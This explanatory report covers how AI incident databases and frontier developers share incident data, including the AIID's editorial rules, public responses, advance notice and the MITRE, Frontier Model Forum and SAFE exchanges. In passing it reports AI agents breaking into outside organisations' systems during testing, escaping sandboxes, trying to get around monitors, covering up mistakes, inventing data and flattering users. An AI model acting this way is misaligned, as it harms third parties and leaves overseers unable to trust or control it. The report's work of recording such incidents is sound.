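# Data-sharing agreements between independent AI incident databases and frontier AI developers' safety teams

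## What incident databases record and what developers know

An AI incident database is a collection of records about events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Its maintainers did not build these systems and work mostly from news stories, court papers and official statements. The developers often have better evidence about the same events, including logs of what a model did and the findings of their own investigators. A data-sharing agreement is a written or informal understanding between a database's maintainers and a developer about what incident data they share, for what use and under what limits.

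An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or acted outside its authorised limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety team investigates misuse, model misbehaviour and harm to users.

Definitions of "incident" vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compare three definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires that an AI system actually caused harm or infringed rights. The AI Incident Database also accepts alleged harm and near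 harm. The AIAAIC collection requires that the event "becomes public", which by its wording excludes events that a company keeps to itself.

### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, began the work that became the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he recalls that AI companies were repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of them. He took the idea for one from aviation and nuclear power, which record their failures systematically. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, launched the database publicly in November 2020 (AI Incident Database, *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff*, 2022) with more than 1,000 reports (Partnership on AI, *Tracking When AI Systems Fail*).

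The Responsible AI Collaborative, which exists to advance the database, now manages the data. The Digital Safety Research Institute took over development of the code, as its parent body, UL Research Institutes, explained in *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. McGregor is executive director and Daniel Atherton is lead editor.

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out how a news story becomes a record. Anyone may submit a source. An editor first stores it as a "report", with its original title, author, date and text, and searches for an existing record of the same event. A regulator's notice about a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance, for example, joins the record that a local newspaper story started. If no record exists, the editor asks five questions:

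- Did a specific event take place?
- Can the editor identify an AI system in it?
- Would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without that system?
- Did someone or something suffer harm, or credibly come close?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

An event that is accepted gets an incident ID, a cautious title, a description of about 500 characters, and entries for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The editors often use words like "reportedly" and "allegedly" because they index public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

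Two of the rules bear directly on frontier developers. By default, the editors exclude model errors that stay inside testing and have no consequential use. They also count an event as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. If a robot behaves dangerously, the event qualifies when a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. By the same logic, the AI Incident Database (AIID) would not record a dangerous answer stopped by a chatbot's filter, though a safety team could learn a good deal from the case. Events that occur during testing can still be recorded. Incident 1633 of July 2026 has four reports attached, including the UK AI Security Institute's own account of unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing.

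In late September 2026, the highest incident number on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was 1697, and the latest report was number 7977. The counts of live records may be slightly lower than these identifiers because editors retire duplicates. The database is growing faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 148 new incident IDs for May to July 2026, compared with 108 in Atherton's roundup for the three months to January.

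Atherton warns that clusters of incidents partly reflect what the editors chose to research, so that increase does not show an equal rise in harm. Election deepfakes in Kosovo led him to work backwards through the local press, which is why the May-to-July batch includes many incidents from Kosovo. His reading shapes much of the collection, since the database's leaderboard credits him with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93.

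### Other public collections

Like the AIID, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) accepts entries from anyone, and reviewers check them before publication. Its scope is wider because it covers controversies as well as harms. One entry concerns OpenAI's scraping of YouTube to train GPT-4. When Agarwal and Nene compared the two databases in May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 incidents and the AIID had 657, and only six of their data fields matched.

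The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to collect news articles from a service called Event Registry, group those about the same event, and label each event an incident or a "hazard", meaning that harm is plausible but has not happened. AI writes the summary and the reasoning behind the label, as in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). In September 2026 the monitor held roughly 17,000 incidents and hazards, making it about ten times the size of the AIID. But its results that month included a study of AI agents that developed a private shorthand in a simulation, which the AIID would probably not accept as an incident.

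The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open-source project, catalogues ways that models, datasets and systems can fail. An entry must describe a weakness, but it need not have harmed anyone. AVID is therefore the closest of the four databases to the engineering problems a safety team works on, and the least suited to counting harm.

None of these collections regularly receives data from inside the companies. Agarwal and Nene concluded that the existing repositories depend on media coverage and voluntary public submissions and have no robust mechanism for technical input. The AIID's editors therefore work with incomplete information. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, treats uncertainty about the cause, the extent of harm and the technical details as unavoidable.

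### What only the developer can add

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The OECD's entry dates the intrusions to between April and July. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 of its own test runs, as Chan reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Editors working from the news could not have done that search.

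A developer can hold logs without knowing what is in them, though. When OpenAI was investigating its own agents that September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "petabytes of agent activity logs" and admitted that the review had gone more slowly than the company wanted, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*.

Incident 1691 in the AIID, a knife attack on three five-year-old boys in Zürich-Oerlikon on 1 October 2024, shows how a database's knowledge of a case can differ from a developer's. The record is based on a Swiss news report published shortly before the accused man's trial for attempted murder. According to the report, prosecutors allege in the indictment that he used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The table below uses the AIID's fields where they exist and adds rows for safeguards and similar cases. The right-hand column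 lists what the provider of a chat service could hold, though OpenAI may not have kept all of it.

| Field | What an outsider can establish | What OpenAI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place | 1 October 2024, Zürich-Oerlikon | When the conversations took place, and over how long |
| Harmed parties | Three boys with serious injuries | Nothing |
| Deployer (here, the user) | The accused, on the prosecutors' account | The history of his account, and any others he held |
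| System | "ChatGPT" | The model version that answered, and its settings |
| What the system did | An allegation that it helped with planning | The transcript, with any refusals |
| Safeguards | Very little | The filters and monitoring then in force, and whether they flagged him |
| Response | Whatever the company or the authorities announce | Account closure, internal findings, later changes to the model |
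| Similar cases | Other cases that reached the press | The number of comparable conversations, including those that no attack followed |

Transcripts are sometimes available from sources other than the developer. Police can recover conversations from a suspect's device, and a court may read them out. The model version and the state of the safeguards are harder to get from anyone but the developer, and they matter because products change while keeping the same name. Atherton and McGregor caution researchers against assuming that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026.

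Only the information in the last row would change what a database can be used for. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 lists 11 new records in which chatbots figure in self-harm, violence or similar risks, including a school stabbing in Finland and a mass shooting at Florida State University. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether such cases arose among very few similar conversations or very many. The AIID's editors advise against turning incident counts into safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, and for a chatbot, the developer holds that measure.

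### Which way the data flows

Developers already get incident data from databases without a contract. The AIID publishes weekly snapshots that anyone can download, and it lists industrial product developers among its users.

Information from developers mostly reaches incident databases through public disclosures. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) recounts that on 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior" by its models, including covering up mistakes and inventing data, and promised to report such misalignment in future. A database editor can add a disclosure like this to a record as another source, but the company chooses the cases, timing and wording, and the editor has no way to ask for what it left out.

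In a two-way arrangement, the editors might send a safety team a draft record, or a group of reports that seem to share a cause, and get back the model version or a count of similar cases, within limits both sides had agreed to beforehand. As of October 2026, no public incident database and frontier developer appear to have published any bilateral agreement, though an unpublished one could exist.

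McGregor's account gives no reason to expect a data-sharing agreement. He put the word "Collaborative" in his organisation's name because he expected companies and governments to collect incidents and share them in a federation. In June 2026 he wrote that after eight years this federation "has not materialized in the way we hoped". Many companies do collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, but a written record of harm can be used as evidence against them in court. In the same post, he advises companies to gather incidents internally and have in-house lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. He mentions wider participation in shared cataloguing only at the end, as a hope.

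### How much stays inside

The only public figure for the number of undisclosed incidents comes from unnamed sources. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026), an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These steps included escaping from sandboxes (sealed test environments), hijacking websites and trying to get around monitors.

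According to that article, the incidents came from both internal testing and the real world, and some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. The total includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. The companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large total. For example, a 5% rate across 400,000 runs would give 20,000 incidents. When Mother Jones covered the story, it described models that "bypassed" their guardrails in internal safety testing, which left out the failed attempts and the real-world incidents.

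The tens of thousands of cases are therefore not directly comparable with the AIID's 1,697. Many of them, as Mills's sources describe them, would not meet the AIID's test for harm or near harm, so an agreement that covered only what the AIID now accepts would leave them unshared.

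## Sharing without a contract: open data, public replies and advance notice

A developer can learn from an incident database and respond to its records without signing anything. The developer's staff can download the records without contacting the database's editors, reply to a record in public, or answer an editor's questions before a record is published. An editor can also send a report to the address where the developer collects complaints about its models, but this only works if somebody at the company reads the report and writes back.

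### Open data

The AI Incident Database's *Terms of Use* (2025) place its incident records, classifications and lists of companies and systems under a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence. Anyone may copy and adapt this data if they credit the source and put any adapted version they publish under the same licence. A company that turns the records into tests for internal use only therefore doesn't have to share those tests.

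The licence does not cover the text of the news reports, the images, or submissions still waiting for review. A safety team therefore gets the editors' summaries with links, and has to get the articles from the publishers. The terms also forbid bots and require permission for commercial use of anything outside the licensed data. A company that downloads the weekly snapshot avoids both restrictions.

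McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, reported that in November 2025 the site sent out enough data for nearly 80,000 complete downloads, and he wondered whether software agents accounted for some of the traffic. To cover rising costs, his organisation now offers "early and guaranteed access" to incident data to sponsors that sell governance and compliance services. The full database remains free to download.

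A safety team could use a record in two ways. One is to write a test. Incident 1609 concerns an allegation that ChatGPT discouraged a Florida pastor from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. From that, a team could:

1. write a set of conversations in which a user describes chest pain and breathlessness but would rather not see a doctor;
2. define a pass, for example that the model urges immediate care and keeps doing so when the user objects;
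3. run the set on every new model before release, and store the incident number with the results.

The other is to write a product requirement. Incident 1375 concerns a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page, the company's systems had flagged the suspect's violent chats, and staff had reviewed them and banned the account, but OpenAI did not alert the police because it saw no credible, imminent threat. Because testing the model's answers would not address that decision, the requirement would set out who reviews flagged chats and what evidence is enough to refer a case to the police.

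A team would probably want software to sort the records first, because there are well over a thousand. MIT's *Incident timeline* already uses a language model to classify the AIID's raw reports by type of risk and severity of harm.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept that the thin technical detail in news stories limits this kind of reuse. Their counterexample is a study that identified 24 sources of risk from the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, but investigators had published detailed reports on that crash, which most AI incidents lack. The missing detail matters less to the company that built the system, because the record alerts it to the problem and it may be able to look up the conversation itself. A competitor can use the record only as a reason to test its own model.

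Some developers have also committed to reading such databases. According to a late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must monitor outside sources for serious incidents, and the Code lists incident databases among them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. But a developer can fix a fault it read about in a database without telling anyone, so the editors won't know that their record prompted the repair.

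### Public replies

In December 2022 the AIID added a form that companies can use to respond to an incident record. Schwartz (2022), in *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, took the idea from computer security, where organisations report attacks on themselves so that others can prepare. She invited anyone "directly or indirectly involved" in an incident to respond, and promised that the site would praise companies that did.

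The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* describes a response as a public, official statement from an entity allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. A response typically explains what happened, why, and what the company is doing to repair the damage and prevent a repeat. A company named in a record can file a response directly or contact the editors first.

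The guide that Atherton and McGregor issued on 1 October 2026 defines a response more widely, as any concrete action taken because of the incident, including action by a regulator, a court, an insurer or a harmed person. Both definitions are on the site. The newer one adds court fines but arguably drops explanations that developers give without taking action. The number of responses in the database therefore doesn't reliably show how often developers reply.

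Developers had rarely replied even before the change. Richards and her co-authors examined the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and found that 48 had at least one report tagged as a response. Of the 163 such reports, 97% did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded what parents, victims or legislators did. Others quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame a customer or supplier. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered.

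One of the five came from Knightscope, whose security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a Californian shopping centre in 2016. The company apologised, gave its own account of the collision and said its robots had covered more than 25,000 miles without any other reported incident. A news report would seldom include such a measure of exposure. The AIID's editors criticised the reply for giving few details about prevention.

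Richards and colleagues found the same gap in the other official replies, including Microsoft's post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. The companies promised to learn from the incidents but did not tell the public what they had learned or what they would do differently.

A developer can also reply on its own website and leave the editors to collect the text. The AIID's record of Gemini's historically inaccurate images includes Google's *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), tagged as a response. The record also includes a news story about Google's apology, with the same tag.

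Posting elsewhere has a legal advantage. Anyone who submits content to the AIID grants the Responsible AI Collaborative a permanent, irrevocable licence to use it, guarantees its accuracy, and agrees to cover claims that arise from it, including lawyers' fees. The Collaborative limits its liability to $100. These terms are common for websites, but a company's lawyers might well object to guaranteeing an account of an incident that its safety team is still investigating.

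More often, the developer's position reaches the database through the press. The AIID's summary of the Florida State University shooting ends with OpenAI denying responsibility. Its summary of the dispute over a voice assistant that sounded like Scarlett Johansson includes the company's statement that the voice belonged to a different actress. Neither summary includes anything from OpenAI's logs.

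### Advance notice

With advance notice, an editor tells the developer about a record before publishing it and invites corrections. Atherton and McGregor's guide has no such step. Editors publish first and may attach a response afterwards. This is reasonable for a record based on a newspaper story, since the developer can read the story too.

The choice matters more when the editor has something unpublished, such as an account from the person harmed. There are three options.

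| Arrangement | What the developer can do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Reply after publication | A factual error stays public until someone corrects it, and a dangerous fault may become widely known before the company can fix it |
| Notice with a fixed deadline | Correct facts, add the model version, fix an urgent fault | The company lets the time run out, or uses it to get its own version out first |
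| Open-ended delay | The same, at its own pace | The record never appears, and users go on running the same risk |

A fixed deadline is the best of these for unpublished material. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days before they publish a vulnerability, because publication shows attackers how to exploit it and the company needs time to fix it. Most records of harm don't show anyone how to carry out an attack, so an editor can set a much shorter limit. The Code of Practice requires signatories to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. A company that can do that should be able to answer a few factual questions in 14 days.

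A company can prolong an embargo indefinitely through requests that each sound fair. It may say that it is still investigating, then that its lawyers need to see the findings, then that a new model is about to replace the one at fault. To prevent this, the editor should put the publication date in the first message and allow at most one extension, for a stated reason and to a stated date. If the reason is that others could copy the method, the editor can leave out the method and publish the rest on time.

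A company can also apply pressure by requesting a correction. If it asks an editor to remove its name because the chatbot runs on a competitor's model, it is making a factual claim that it can support with evidence. A request to change "encouraged" to "discussed", or an objection that the record is unfair while its users' safety is improving, is about emphasis. The editor should check the wording against the source and keep it if the source supports it.

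Under the AIID's rules, editors must correct errors openly and should change a description only when new information changes what is known about the event, the harm or AI's role. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may revise or remove the record. But the Collaborative's terms of use let it delete submitted content without notice. A public log of developers' requests and their outcomes would make undisclosed concessions easier to detect. A developer has no power to stop publication without a contract, though a contract can give it formal rights of review.

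The AIID's public pages link to a queue of pending submissions, so an editor who intends to give advance notice should keep the material out of that queue until the deadline passes.

### Reports to a developer's intake channel

A flaw report describes a weakness that someone else can reproduce, such as a prompt that reliably gets a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice. An incident report describes a single event that affected someone, and the same case can lead to both kinds of report.

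In March 2025 Longpre and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argued that AI companies were far behind the software industry in handling reports from outsiders. McGregor was among the co-authors. They made three proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard form, with the system version, the time and the steps to reproduce the flaw, and should follow agreed rules of conduct.
- Developers should run disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, with a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to pursue people who test in good faith.
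- A shared body should pass reports on to every company affected, since a trick that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on others.

In 2025 the companies' channels did not fit this design well. OpenAI and Google paid outsiders for reporting security bugs, but directed people with ordinary complaints about a model's answers to feedback forms. Anthropic took reports of unsafe model behaviour at an e-mail address for user safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered safe harbours to security researchers who followed their rules. Companies revise these terms often, so an editor should read the current version before sending anything.

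The Code of Practice has since put outsiders in a stronger position by requiring signatories to let users and third parties report incidents through clear channels. In its late 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal incident plans with on-call staff and had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. This is evidence that OpenAI can act on a problem, but outsiders who report one still do not know what response to expect.

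A safe harbour is of limited use to an editor, who usually has not tested the system and is passing on a report that someone else was harmed. The editor needs a case number, a named contact and a date for a reply. Bug-bounty programmes, which pay for reports of flaws, can make matters worse because many require the reporter to stay silent until the company agrees to publication. An editor who files a harm report through one may unintentionally accept an embargo with no end date.

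### A worked example

Suppose a woman writes to an AIID editor that a chatbot told her brother he could stop taking his heart medication, and that he spent four days in hospital. She attaches screenshots. No newspaper has covered the case.

The editor first checks whether the case qualifies. It does, because the brother acted on the answer and came to harm. If he had ignored the answer, the AIID would normally treat the case as a product error. The database also works from public sources, so the family would have to publish a statement or agree to speak to a journalist before a record could appear.

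The editor then asks the brother, whose conversation it was, what he is willing to share. The brother should export the conversation before anyone contacts the company, in case it closes his account.

The message to the developer should contain:

- the name of the product and any model name visible on the screen;
- the date of the conversation and a paraphrase of the advice;
- the harm in general terms ("a hospital stay of several days");
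- the draft title and description;
- a request to preserve the logs;
- a reference number and the date of publication.

It should also ask which model version answered, whether any safeguard flagged the conversation, how many similar cases the company knows of, what it has changed since, and whether the draft contains any errors.

The editor leaves out the brother's name, account details, age and hospital. The editor should also leave out the exact wording of the chat, because the developer may be able to find the account by searching its logs for a sentence that looks anonymous to an outsider. If the brother wants the company to look at his conversation, he can send the link himself and quote the reference number, so the editor never handles his account details.

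Fourteen days is long enough to wait. If the editor can get the chatbot to repeat the advice, other users are at risk now, so the editor should file a flaw report the same day and ask for an acknowledgement within two days.

If no answer comes and the family's statement is public, the editor publishes on the date given. The description might read: "A chatbot reportedly told a user that he could stop taking prescribed heart medication, and he allegedly spent several days in hospital." In the AIID's field for editor's notes, the editor can add that, as of 15 September, the developer had not answered questions sent on 1 September. The note should say no more than that, because the company may have something to hide, or the message may have gone to an inbox that nobody reads.

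If the company replies with evidence that the brother used another company's product, the editor has reason to stop and check. If it says the chatbot also warned him to see a doctor, the editor should record that as the company's account and can check it against his exported conversation. If it asks the editor to wait for an internal review, the editor should keep the original date, because the findings can be added later.

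Had a newspaper already reported the case, the editor could publish at once and send the same questions that day.

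## Confidential exchanges between members

In a confidential exchange, several organisations pool information about failures and attacks and agree to keep it among themselves, whereas an editor who writes to one developer can learn at most what that developer knows about one case. A member typically sends a report to the body that runs the exchange, which may remove names and other identifying details before passing it on to other members. The public may later see general advice or a selected case.

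MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, launched an exchange for AI incidents in October 2024. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, have had an agreement with each other since March 2025. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a draft from August 2026, and nobody has yet reported an incident under it.

### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative

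MITRE (2024) designed its exchange for attacks and accidents involving AI systems already in use. Anyone can submit an incident through a public web form. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership as a "trusted contributor", which would give it access to anonymised records of incidents elsewhere. MITRE did not explain in its launch announcement how it chooses among applicants.

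The records follow a security standard called STIX 2.1 (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024, *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*). A STIX file, or bundle, breaks an event into linked objects such as the attacker, the technique and the target. Security teams already exchange information about ordinary cyberattacks this way, so their software can read an AI incident without anyone retyping it. Colter and colleagues most want to capture the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how somebody noticed the incident.

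One of their public case studies covers Ray, a program for spreading AI work across many computers. One of Ray's interfaces did not check whether a user had permission to run jobs, and security scans left this out because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. Over seven months, unknown attackers used the gap to steal information and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. The format works well for a case like this because a company that receives it as a bundle can check whether it runs Ray, close the interface and search its logs for the same technique.

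The format would be less useful for the case of the man who stopped his heart medication on a chatbot's advice. That case involves no attacker or attack technique, and nearly everything a safety team would want to know is in the conversation. Someone could report it on MITRE's form as an accident, but the record would be mostly free text.

MITRE named 16 collaborators on the wider project, including Microsoft, Intel, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and Verizon Business, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The group that receives records may differ from the list of collaborators, so a developer missing from the list could still receive them.

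MITRE ATLAS, a free public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, includes the Ray case. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) set out plans to add more real-world observations to ATLAS and to circulate anonymised incidents faster. MITRE gave no count of reports or recipients at the launch or with the 2025 plan, so it is hard to judge how much information members exchange.

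### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is the only one of the three known to connect the leading developers with each other. All of the Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the agreement, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers settling what they could share. It had already tried a looser version, in which it alerted researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) or OpenAI published a report on misuse.

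The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- **Weaknesses** that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** to the models themselves, such as the methods of a group trying to break in and manipulate one.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

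Much of what public databases record falls outside these categories. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm in an ordinary conversation, nobody has bypassed a safeguard or attacked the model, and the harm is not large-scale in the Forum's sense. An agent that escapes its test environment fits better, since the Forum lists model autonomy and offensive cyber capability as examples.

Recipients may use what they learn only for specified safety and security purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including better detection of misuse, new evaluations, and synthetic training data to close known safety gaps. Publishing a record of what happened is not among them. The closest is "safety research", which would cover publication only on a generous reading.

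The same brief, from May 2026, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which every participant gives and receives. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that crosses a defined threshold. Incident response is containing the damage. The Forum argues that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report, and that near misses and minor incidents belong in voluntary channels.

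The first claim is plausible, because few companies would volunteer a weakness if doing so also triggered a regulatory deadline. The second has a drawback that the Forum, which its member companies support, has less reason to discuss. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to state officials cited in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The public learned of such cases from companies, their victims, independent researchers and government testers. If events below the threshold are reported only to a members' exchange, outsiders may never hear of them.

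#### What outsiders cannot verify

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that these had helped them improve their systems. The Forum had also used the material to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, questions in biology or computer security that have both legitimate and harmful uses. In May the Forum described the first year's results as promising.

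All of this comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself, whose *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three public updates, the latest from May 2026. None includes the text of the agreement or the number of items members have shared. Outsiders cannot find out whether all six companies contribute or one supplies most of the material, how long a company waits before warning the others, or how many recipients fixed a weakness after hearing about it. Since sharing is voluntary, a member could stop contributing and remain listed as a signatory.

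The summer of 2026 would have been a good test of the agreement. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and that Anthropic, Meta and Google then announced that their own AI had hacked other organisations. Four of the six members therefore had a similar kind of failure. Perhaps a warning from one of them prompted the others to search their logs, in which case the agreement worked, or perhaps they learned of each other's incidents from the news. The Forum could settle this by publishing when members notified each other, without revealing how any of the attacks worked.

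The Forum also planned a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In June 2026, its executive director, Chris Meserole, still referred to six member firms in testimony to a subcommittee (Meserole, 2026), and there is no public sign that the pilot has begun. The Forum's definition of information sharing includes civil society, but its stated next steps concern other developers and governments.

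### The SAFE draft

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies and other organisations that promotes open AI tools for cyber defence. The alliance formed on 27 July 2026 and had more than 120 members by 4 August, when the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on the draft. NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting. Hugging Face had been a victim of the attack by OpenAI's agents weeks earlier.

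The draft is open to developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that a member would have to report:

- an AI system gets into or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation;
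- it breaches confidential information;
- it goes on probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to preserve the evidence, including prompts, the agent's traces, its calls to other software, and its permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA executive, compared the software that surrounds an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. He took the analogy from NASA's aviation reporting system, on which SAFE is modelled.

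One clause deals directly with the events of that summer: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A belief that the target was simulated would not exempt an event from reporting. Without such a rule, a developer could treat a real intrusion as a badly configured test and not report it.

#### The deadlines

Axios and Cybersecurity Dive between them give five time limits. Suppose a company discovers on Thursday 1 October that its agent has broken into a supplier's server and exposed data belonging to the company's customers. If every deadline runs from discovery, the company would have to:

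1. tell the supplier as soon as possible;
2. notify its customers of a credible exposure by Sunday 4 October, within 72 hours;
3. send SAFE a first confidential report by Wednesday 7 October, the fourth business day;
4. publish a preliminary factual report by 31 October, within 30 days;
5. provide an update on repairs by 30 December, within 90 days.

The fourth step matters most to a public database but is the weakest. A member would publish only "when appropriate", subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, and nearly every serious incident involves at least one of those. A stronger rule would require a member that misses the 30-day deadline to publish a short notice that an incident occurred, with the reason for the delay and a new date.

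OpenAI has since set shorter public deadlines. Under the process it announced in September 2026, it discloses a misalignment incident within six business days if the case is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Larger investigations, particularly those involving third parties, can take longer, and the supplier's case would probably be one of these. OpenAI's own staff decide which group a case belongs to, whereas SAFE would define reportable events in advance and apply the same list to every member.

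#### What SAFE would do with the reports

The alliance would analyse the reports for failures that recur across companies, notify those affected and recommend controls. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and model configurations for others to reuse. For instance, if three members reported agents that escaped through the same kind of network proxy, SAFE could publish a test for that weakness without naming the members.

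Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, expects near misses to be the most valuable part of the SAFE exchange. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, he said that an agent that tries and fails to cross a boundary seldom makes the news, but that other companies running similar systems need to know about it. The AI Incident Database (AIID) would usually reject such an event under its near-harm rule, so SAFE could collect reports that the public databases cannot.

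The exchange could not handle a four-day report on each of the tens of thousands of cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reportedly investigating. The Forum's May brief warns of the same problem, in which information arrives without enough context for anyone to act on it. Under a workable rule, members might report new kinds of failure individually and give a monthly count of the rest.

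#### Who has joined, and what protects them

Cybersecurity Dive reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the Open Secure AI Alliance as of August 2026. InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026) names Amazon and Microsoft as members. It does not name Google, but its list is partial. Joining the alliance does not commit a company to SAFE, since its rules are not final.

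OpenAI has supported collective action in other ways, such as joining more than 130 companies in August in calling for a coordinated response to AI-enabled security threats, as described in Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. Six weeks after the SAFE draft appeared, OpenAI wrote that the industry still lacked a common framework with explicit standards for disclosing misalignment, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI offered its own process as a first step and said it would develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

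SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that report their own incidents. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But NVIDIA is one of the drafting companies, and the two developers behind that summer's best-known intrusions, whose willingness to share would be better evidence, were outside the alliance.

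The draft would also require SAFE to be neutral, with no single vendor or part of the industry controlling its findings. Its neutrality will depend on who appoints its leaders and who can read the raw reports. Government observers, even without a vote, would particularly concern a company that fears enforcement.

In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page still presented SAFE as a request for comments. It does not appear to have been adopted since, so its deadlines do not yet bind anyone.

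### The three exchanges compared

| Question | MITRE's initiative | Frontier Model Forum agreement | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Launched October 2024 | Signed March 2025 | Proposal, August 2026 |
| Who may join? | Organisations that MITRE accepts after they submit an incident | The Forum's six member companies | Developers, deployers, cloud providers, researchers, infrastructure operators and others |
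| What do members submit? | Attacks and accidents involving AI systems in use | Weaknesses, threats and capabilities of concern | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information, continued probing and some near misses |
| Must they submit? | Only to be considered for access | No | Yes, within four business days |
| Who sees it? | Trusted contributors, in anonymised form | Member companies | The exchange and affected organisations; the role of observers needs settling |
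| What reaches the public? | Case studies and defences in ATLAS | Occasional progress updates | Recommendations, and members' 30-day reports "when appropriate" |
| Which frontier developers take part? | Microsoft collaborated on the project | All six members | None yet; Amazon and Microsoft belong to the alliance |
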